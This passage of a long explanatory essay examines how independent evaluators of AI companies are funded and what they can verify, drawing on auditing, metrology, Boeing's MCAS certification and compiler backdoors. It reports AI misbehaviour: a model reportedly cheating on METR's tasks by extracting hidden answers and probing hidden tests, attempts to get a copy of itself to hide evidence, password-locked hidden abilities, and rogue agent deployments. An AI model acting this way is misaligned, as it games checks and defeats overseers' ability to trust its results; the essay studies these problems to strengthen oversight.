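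Anthropic admits much of this in its announcement, which says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic says it is funding the work directly because the work is urgent. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access and waived its right to block what they publish. But it told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). If Faculty is one of these, Anthropic has the most control over the evaluator that already has the most reason to please it.

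### The case for paying evaluators

An audit needs enough people to get through a large amount of work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that employee-level access gives the six researchers as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, training documents and incident reports, and that they also have to design their own tests. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. A firm of Accenture's size could send more people and replace them when they leave.

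Evaluators also compete for staff with the companies they evaluate. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI developers, where pay is "skyrocketing", and that fundraising partly limits whom it can recruit. Donations are also unpredictable, and a charity whose main donor loses interest may have to stop in the middle of a study. A five-year contract would let it follow a model from training to release. It also seems fair that a company selling a risky product, rather than donors, should pay for its inspection.

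More money may not solve the staffing problem quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has since said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. There may be too few qualified people, in which case Accenture will be competing to hire the same ones. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that a steady market could lead more people to train for this work. This bill in the US Congress would have the government license independent organisations to check developers' safety.

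I think this is a good argument for paying evaluators, but not for letting developers choose them. Licensing alone wouldn't be enough, since the auditors who hid most of Gujarat's pollution were licensed. If AI companies could choose among licensed verifiers, those verifiers might hide problems too. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft parts of the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

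Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose something closer to the Gujarat experiment. Each leading company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. One such contribution would be a large sum for an organisation of METR's size. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate any that worked with a single company for too long. The plan's weakness is that participation would be voluntary. Plants in Gujarat could not opt out of being audited, but the AI companies could leave together if they disliked the results.

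Professional discipline would also help, by increasing the penalties for those caught reporting falsely. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of assessors, channels for complaints, and published disciplinary decisions, with expulsion where appropriate. In most places, AI evaluators have no licence comparable to the one a financial auditor can lose for signing false accounts.

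### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Regardless of how it is funded, an evaluator learns a good deal from the developer's staff, who have incentives too. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In a public note quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they would keep working with outside assessors. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal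 that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The fired researchers give a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever doing so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

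The two accounts agree that contact with outsiders was at issue, at least for Balesni and Korbak. They disagree about whether the contact broke a rule and whether it was the true reason for the firings. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't properly publish about former employees, or it may have none worth publishing. An independent person could check this directly by reading the investigation file and the messages to METR, but no outsider has reported doing so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi says that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about what these three people sent to METR.

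Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. So far OpenAI hasn't done that, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who notices something METR ought to know is safer saying nothing if she can't tell which conversations her employer permits and has just seen it escort METR's main contact out of the building. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI could reassure them without disclosing anything about the three, by doing what their letter asked and setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

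## Who checks the checker, and where does the checking end?

In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges remeasured the factories' emissions to check whether the auditors had reported them truthfully. A sceptic could ask who checked the college staff, and then who checked those people. The same question applies to equipment, since even an honest inspector would report wrong readings from a badly adjusted soot meter.

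Every check relies on an instrument, a record or a person that could also be checked. Philosophers call the resulting series a regress. The engineer who reads the forty transcripts relies on the software that saved them, and if she inspects the software, she relies on the tools she inspects it with. Nobody can finish an endless series of checks, so if checking is worth anything, it must be reasonable to stop somewhere.

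People usually stop in one of three places:

- at a fixed foundation that everyone agrees to treat as given, such as the definition of a unit
- at agreement between independent routes, when methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way give the same answer
- at the point where another check would cost more than it is worth

### A cylinder outside Paris

Until 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault outside Paris. Nobody could check whether the cylinder weighed exactly a kilogram, because it did so by definition. When scientists compared it with its official copies, they found the masses had drifted apart by around 50 micrograms over a century. They couldn't tell whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it.

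The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any laboratory with the right equipment can reproduce it. This definition rests on agreement between independent measurements. Before adopting it, specialists required at least three independent experiments to agree on the constant to within a few parts in 100 million. The experiments had to include two different methods, one that balances a weight against an electromagnetic force and one that counts the atoms in a silicon sphere.

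A pharmacist's scale is several steps away from that foundation. A technician tests the scale with a steel weight, a calibration laboratory compares the weight with a better one, and a national institute calibrates the laboratory's weight. A measurement is traceable if records show an unbroken chain of calibrations back to the reference and each laboratory states how much uncertainty its step adds. If the errors are independent, the uncertainties combine as

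*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃²).

Suppose the institute's step adds 0.01 milligrams of uncertainty, the laboratory's 0.03 and the technician's 0.1. The total is about 0.105 milligrams, nearly all of it from the technician, so a better national standard would hardly help the pharmacist.

Accreditation bodies send assessors to calibration laboratories and have several laboratories measure the same object without knowing each other's results. The accreditation bodies also review one another. This is circular, but the comparisons will probably show when one laboratory's measurements drift from the rest.

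Nobody in the minister's chain stated how uncertain the score was. A score of 3 in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and that range covers only chance, not a faulty scoring script. A developer could easily publish that range. Making the score traceable would be much harder, because there is no standard unit of hacking ability to calibrate a test against. Even in the pharmacy, traceability shows only that the scale weighs correctly, not that the right drug is on it.

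### Fifty-nine invoices

Financial auditors can't examine every transaction, so they decide in advance how large a risk of missing a serious error they will accept. They think about it with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own procedures miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Auditors can't change the first two, but they can lower detection risk by examining more.

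Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and that an error counts as serious if more than 5% of invoices are wrong. By the same arithmetic as in the search for sandbagging, *n* randomly drawn invoices will show no errors with probability 0.95^*n* if 5% are wrong. She needs enough invoices to bring that chance down to the detection risk she can afford:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk she can afford | Invoices to examine, finding no errors |
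|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 55 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |

In the last row the auditor gives the company no credit, and 59 clean invoices still give her 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. If she finds one error, she needs 93 invoices with no other errors to reach the same conclusion. Trusting the company's procedures saves her only 14 invoices here (41 instead of 55), and she has to test those procedures before relying on them.

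The formula looks more exact than it is. Inherent and control risk are judgements, and multiplying them can understate the combined risk if they share a cause. For example, an executive who wants to invent sales may also be able to overrule the staff who would have caught him.

The sampling arithmetic also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false invoice. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for several years accepted documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself as evidence of money at a Singapore bank, without asking the bank. A larger sample of such documents wouldn't have helped. The auditors needed another way to check whether the money was there, such as writing to the bank.

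Auditors stop checking partly because of cost, and they use materiality to decide which errors they can accept missing. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. Many auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that a smaller error can matter too, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. For the minister, the difference between 9 and 11 break-ins is material because the developer's danger mark is 10, but the difference between 3 and 4 is immaterial.

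When several firms audit parts of a large corporate group, international standards make the lead auditor responsible for the whole opinion. She has to assess the other auditors' competence and independence, and direct and review their work. US rules also let her divide the responsibility, but then her report must disclose that another firm audited part of the group and how large that part was. A system card could make a similar disclosure about the contractor's mock network.

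In 2023 the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The US government oversees the board, and after that the checking is up to Congress, journalists and anyone who has lost money.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA's

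The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers. It authorises some of their engineers to act on its behalf, although the manufacturers pay them. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they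 did not. Those engineers were relying on a description of an earlier version of MCAS, much as someone might apply an old test result to a new model checkpoint.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House transportation committee found in its 2020 final report that Boeing had withheld this from the FAA, and that some of the engineers authorised to act for the agency had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure.

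An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had spread the information about MCAS across documents, which made the whole system hard to assess. The panel thought FAA staff would probably have demanded further review if they had known the details.

These findings don't show that delegation is always a mistake. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was sound overall and had helped make flying very safe. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical system before delegating decisions about that system.

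That seems the right lesson. The FAA could not have repeated every calculation, but it depended on Boeing even to tell it which ones deserved attention. An auditor who let the company choose the 59 invoices to check would have the same problem.

### The login program with a hidden password

Software can go wrong in a way that even careful reading won't reveal. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for the machine. Thompson altered one so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a hidden password that let him in.

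Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. So Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source and add both alterations whenever it translated itself. Then he removed the alterations from the source. A suspicious colleague could now read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong. If she rebuilt the compiler from clean source, she would get another corrupted compiler, because she would have to build it with the corrupted one.

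Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Taken literally, that would rule out using almost any computer. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a way out that needs only a second compiler, written independently of the first:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the source code of the suspect one. The result is a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect one, although its instructions will differ.
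2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two will be identical if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always translates the same source in the same way. They will differ if it contains Thompson's alterations, unless the second compiler contains matching ones. The second compiler can have faults, even back doors, as long as none affects this comparison. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance without knowing which second compiler the defender would pick.

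Other programmers have instead tried to build software starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. In 2023, the GNU Guix project announced that it could build its software collection starting from a program of 357 bytes. The build still relies on a processor and an operating system that the person hasn't checked.

Neither method helps if the source code itself is malicious. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to the compression software xz for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, Jia Tan hid a back door in the files the project released. Anyone who rebuilt the software from those files would have reproduced the back door exactly. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should.

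### How to test a detector for something nobody has seen

An accountant knows what a false invoice is, and Wheeler knew how a corrupted compiler would affect his comparison, but researchers who study something new may not know what a correct result looks like. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that this traps them in the "experimenters' regress".

Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. A good detector would register the waves if they were reaching the Earth and stay quiet if they weren't. Physicists therefore couldn't tell whose detector was good without knowing whether the waves were there, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins concluded that experiments alone couldn't have settled the dispute,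 and that physicists' reputations and powers of persuasion helped to end it.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, replied in 1994 that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Weber had reported that his detector and another group's registered signals at the same moment, but he had mixed up two time zones, so the recordings were about four hours apart. His critics also fed artificial pulses into their detectors and showed that their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than his. Collins answered that detecting artificial pulses shows only that a detector can find signals that resemble them. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras argued in 2002 that Collins had rediscovered a puzzle known to the ancient Greek sceptics, which applies to every kind of knowledge and has never stopped scientists from reaching agreement by argument.

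Franklin is more convincing about Weber, since one can see that two recordings come from different times without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Collins's point about artificial pulses still holds, and later physicists tried to get around it. In 2010 a small team secretly added a false signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning in 2011 that it was fake. The first real detection came in 2015, at two LIGO sites about 3,000 kilometres apart. In 2017 the detectors registered two neutron stars colliding, and 1.7 seconds later a space telescope detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. A sceptic would now have to believe that two very different kinds of instrument had made matching mistakes within two seconds of each other.

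Tests for hidden behaviour in AI models face Collins's problem. If a test for sabotage finds none, the model may be harmless or the test may be poor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a developer that trains a model to show a dangerous ability only when someone enters a password. Testers without the password might never find the ability. Harack and colleagues therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

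Testers can build a model that hides something and see whether their colleagues catch it, much as the LIGO team planted fake signals in its own data. But success shows only that the colleagues can catch the kinds of hiding the testers thought to plant. Testers don't yet have an independent check like the gamma rays that helped confirm one of LIGO's detections.

### Two more checks or nine

Even when another check would be useful, it may not be worth the money. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a safety claim is wrong, that acting on a wrong claim would cost $1 million, and that each check costs $6,000 and catches half of the errors still present. The first check saves $20,000 on average, the second $10,000 and the third only $5,000, so it makes sense to stop after two. If the loss were $100 million, nine checks would be worth paying for.

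A ninth check that resembled the first eight would probably catch much less than half of the remaining errors, so for large risks it is better to spend the money on different kinds of check. The calculation also depends on whose loss is counted. If a failure would cost the public $100 million but the developer only $1 million, a developer that counts only its own loss will stop after two checks.

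### Which model took the test?

Several technical tools could replace some of the trust in an AI evaluation with proof. The simplest is a cryptographic commitment. A developer runs a file, such as a model's weights, through a public formula that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. In practice nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't later claim it committed to a different model. An evaluator can commit to the test questions in the same way before the test starts.

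However, a commitment doesn't show that anybody used the file. The developer could publish the fingerprint of one model and test another. If the developer signed a record of which model it ran on which test and what the model output, the signature would show who made the record and that nobody had altered it since. Others would still have to take the developer's word that the record was true. Song (2026) makes this objection in *FlashProve-Next* to signed receipts from AI companies, which come from the party whose cheating they are meant to reveal.

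Some secure chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. An outsider can then trace the signature back to the manufacturer.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a small system built to test AI models inside a sealed area of hardware. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, and neither sees the other's files. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The system publishes this statement in a public log. Users can later ask for a signed statement that the model answering them is the one in the log.

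The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics chip, the kind that normally runs AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had to be compressed to fit into the sealed area. On one test of general knowledge, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the uncompressed version 58.9%. The hardware can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike.

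Hardware has improved since then. Nvidia's graphics chips now have sealed areas, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of using them at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a larger one. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still named the lack of support for several graphics chips working together as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that also encrypts the links between chips, which matters because the largest models don't fit on a single chip.

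The regress continues past the chip, because an outsider still has to trust its manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to physical snooping among the things that could fail. Schnabl and his co-authors suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, since one broken chip is enough to expose the model or the test questions.

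### Proof without trusting the chip

A mathematical proof could remove the manufacturer from the chain of trust. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally.

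An outside evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers now get. Outsiders currently accept this identity claim mostly on the developer's word.

The main difficulty is that AI models normally calculate with rounded numbers, and the rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so the FlashProve team proved statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the whole-number version's preferred words, and none matched all the way through. Unless a developer served the whole-number version to its customers, the proofs would apply to a closely related model rather than the one customers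 use.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes the same approach with models of about 30 billion parameters. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. That seems affordable for a safety test, but the longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens, and a model trying to break into a network can easily produce more. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights anyone can already download.

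Song's system checks random samples of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding, so it doesn't need the whole-number version. At the default setting, though, a company could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more work. The largest model Song reports putting through the full proof has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

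These systems need checking too. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal version whose security properties a computer has verified, and the code that people run. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. A person has to read the formal statements to check whether they mean what the paper claims. The team also wrote two separate programs for checking proofs, which agreed on every test proof. This resembles Wheeler's comparison, although one team wrote both programs.

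None of this is in routine use for safety evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt FlashProve. Secure hardware is closer to routine use. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already runs a service that lets customers verify which model, software and standing instructions it has approved.

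In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling deployed AI models and finds that fifteen rely on technology found in commercial products. But that rating doesn't mean the whole mechanism works, and Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari considers none of the twenty adequate against a state determined to cheat.

### A perfect record of a bad test

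If the developer in the minister's example had used all of these tools, an outsider could be nearly certain that this model took this test and that the scoring script counted 3 successes. But if the script missed nine others, the hardware would attest to the wrong number. The proof also wouldn't show whether the contractor's mock network resembled a real one. Song explicitly does not cover whether outside tools give the model true information, so a developer could feed the model false error messages and still produce a valid proof.

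A developer could also run the test many times and publish only the best result. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the danger threshold by luck, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of doing so at least once, and each attestation would still be genuine. To prevent this, the developer would have to announce each run in a public log before it starts, and someone would have to make sure that no runs took place elsewhere.

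In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification that countries might use to rule out such hidden activity. These include security features in chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, power meters, and protection for whistleblowers. The layers that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers have done much more work on them. Baker and his co-authors point out that even if every layer worked and a model was shown to score below a limit, it would take a separate analysis to show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

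Somebody therefore has to examine the test, which is difficult if its questions are secret. Evaluators have good reason to keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But Harack et al. point out that a secret test can also be a way of spying. A government might test whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn something about the rival's army. The rival would want to inspect the test first, and the government might want to verify that inspection.

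They don't claim to have solved this problem, but their suggestions include inspectors from neutral countries and tests that several parties develop separately. If the tests produced different results for the same model, the parties would examine the tests more closely, and might bring in people to do it.

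## What do outside evaluators of AI companies check, and what do they take on trust?

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves and read documents the public never sees. They still take much of what the company tells them on trust, including that the documents are complete. How much they take on trust varies between assessments, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

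| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor must assume | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, with information the company supplies about it | Much of what the company says is true | Yes, the best practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public material, about the company as well as its models | The company's records are genuine and nothing important is missing | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
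| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, decision-making processes and risks | The company has not gone to great lengths to deceive | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough access to expose deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not yet |

According to Brundage and colleagues, only an AAL-4 audit can rule out serious deception, so an auditor at any lower level has to assume that the company isn't hiding anything important.

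In the minister's case, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the break-in test on a model the developer supplies, and accept the developer's word that the tax authority will get the same model. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the engineers who ran the original forty attempts and read the emails approving the release. An AAL-3 auditor would also look at how the developer guards the model against theft and uses its unreleased models. A developer that had run a second set of tests, got worse results and destroyed the records might still fool an AAL-3 auditor, but should not be able to fool an AAL-4 auditor.

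Most outside assessments in January 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products, so they fell short even of AAL-1. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits need technology that isn't ready, and companies would have to reorganise to allow them. The levels grade the audit, not the company, so an AAL-3 audit could find that a company is dangerous, and readers would have good reason to believe the finding.

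### Answers in good faith

METR has published a series of assessments since 2025, usually stating which information it had to take from the company. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including test results, observations of models in use, and trials with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR also had its own earlier measurements of three Claude models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

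METR said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. This puts the review at about AAL-1. Answers given in good faith can still be wrong, as when a prompt told Claude it had no internet access and the people who wrote the prompt apparently believed this.

An evaluator can find faults in an argument without measuring anything. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted version, so it could tell readers about the gaps in the public one. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May it published its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which also covered a survey of the company's staff. In the original version of that review, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately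 supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR thought the risk probably was low, but Anthropic's argument alone did not give readers good enough grounds to believe it.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

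Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR could therefore measure some of what the agents could do. The companies also filled in questionnaires and supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored the agents. METR relied much more on these answers to judge whether a company would catch a rogue agent, although it had recently tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside.

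METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The public report did not need the companies' approval, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

A company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved its disclosures. Such a rule can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 40% of companies would get an embarrassing result, and that half of these would leave while all the others stayed. Only 25% of the companies in the report would then have an embarrassing result. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did leave, but readers of the report can't rule it out.

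METR also explains how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. Any careful author would leave out such claims, but METR's hope of being invited back may have influenced which claims it put in that category. METR stands by its conclusions, and its description of these pressures helps readers somewhat in allowing for them.

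### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a version called "railfree", apparently without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, and provided updated answers to the questionnaire and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon on its standard software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

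The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if she counts it as success, and 40% if she discards the five attempts where it cheated.

METR reports all three results for Sol:

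| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to use the model to write software. But the minister is worried about break-ins, and a model that gets hold of hidden files has shown something close to the ability she fears.

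METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement had not worked, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on trusting OpenAI than a reader would expect from an independent evaluation.

METR saw some of the model's cheating itself but relied on OpenAI for reports of other incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and OpenAI had reported them, so METR took some comfort that the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But a model that misbehaves openly is easier to catch than one that hides it well. METR acknowledges that it might worry more if a future model appeared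 better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It says that testing before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. The two sides informally understood that this approval was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Five weeks earlier, METR had published the *Frontier Risk Report*, which OpenAI had no right to block. A reader therefore can't infer the terms of an assessment from the names of the evaluator and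 the company.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each new danger.

METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

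The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The material included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- figures on the computing used for training and on how efficiently Anthropic used it
- staff numbers, and records of which staff had contributed to progress
- the amount of code that staff produced and how much they used AI agents
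- internal surveys and documents about research done by AI
- about fifteen interviews with key staff

The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR had asked for. METR also spent a lot of time with the two Anthropic researchers it thinks know the most about measuring the speed-up. They collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Anthropic was therefore helping to check itself, although METR might not have understood the data without their help.

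METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but not all of them did, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

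According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two reasons METR gave why its figure could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, which may be where AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the figure could be too low, for example if Anthropic automates more of its research.

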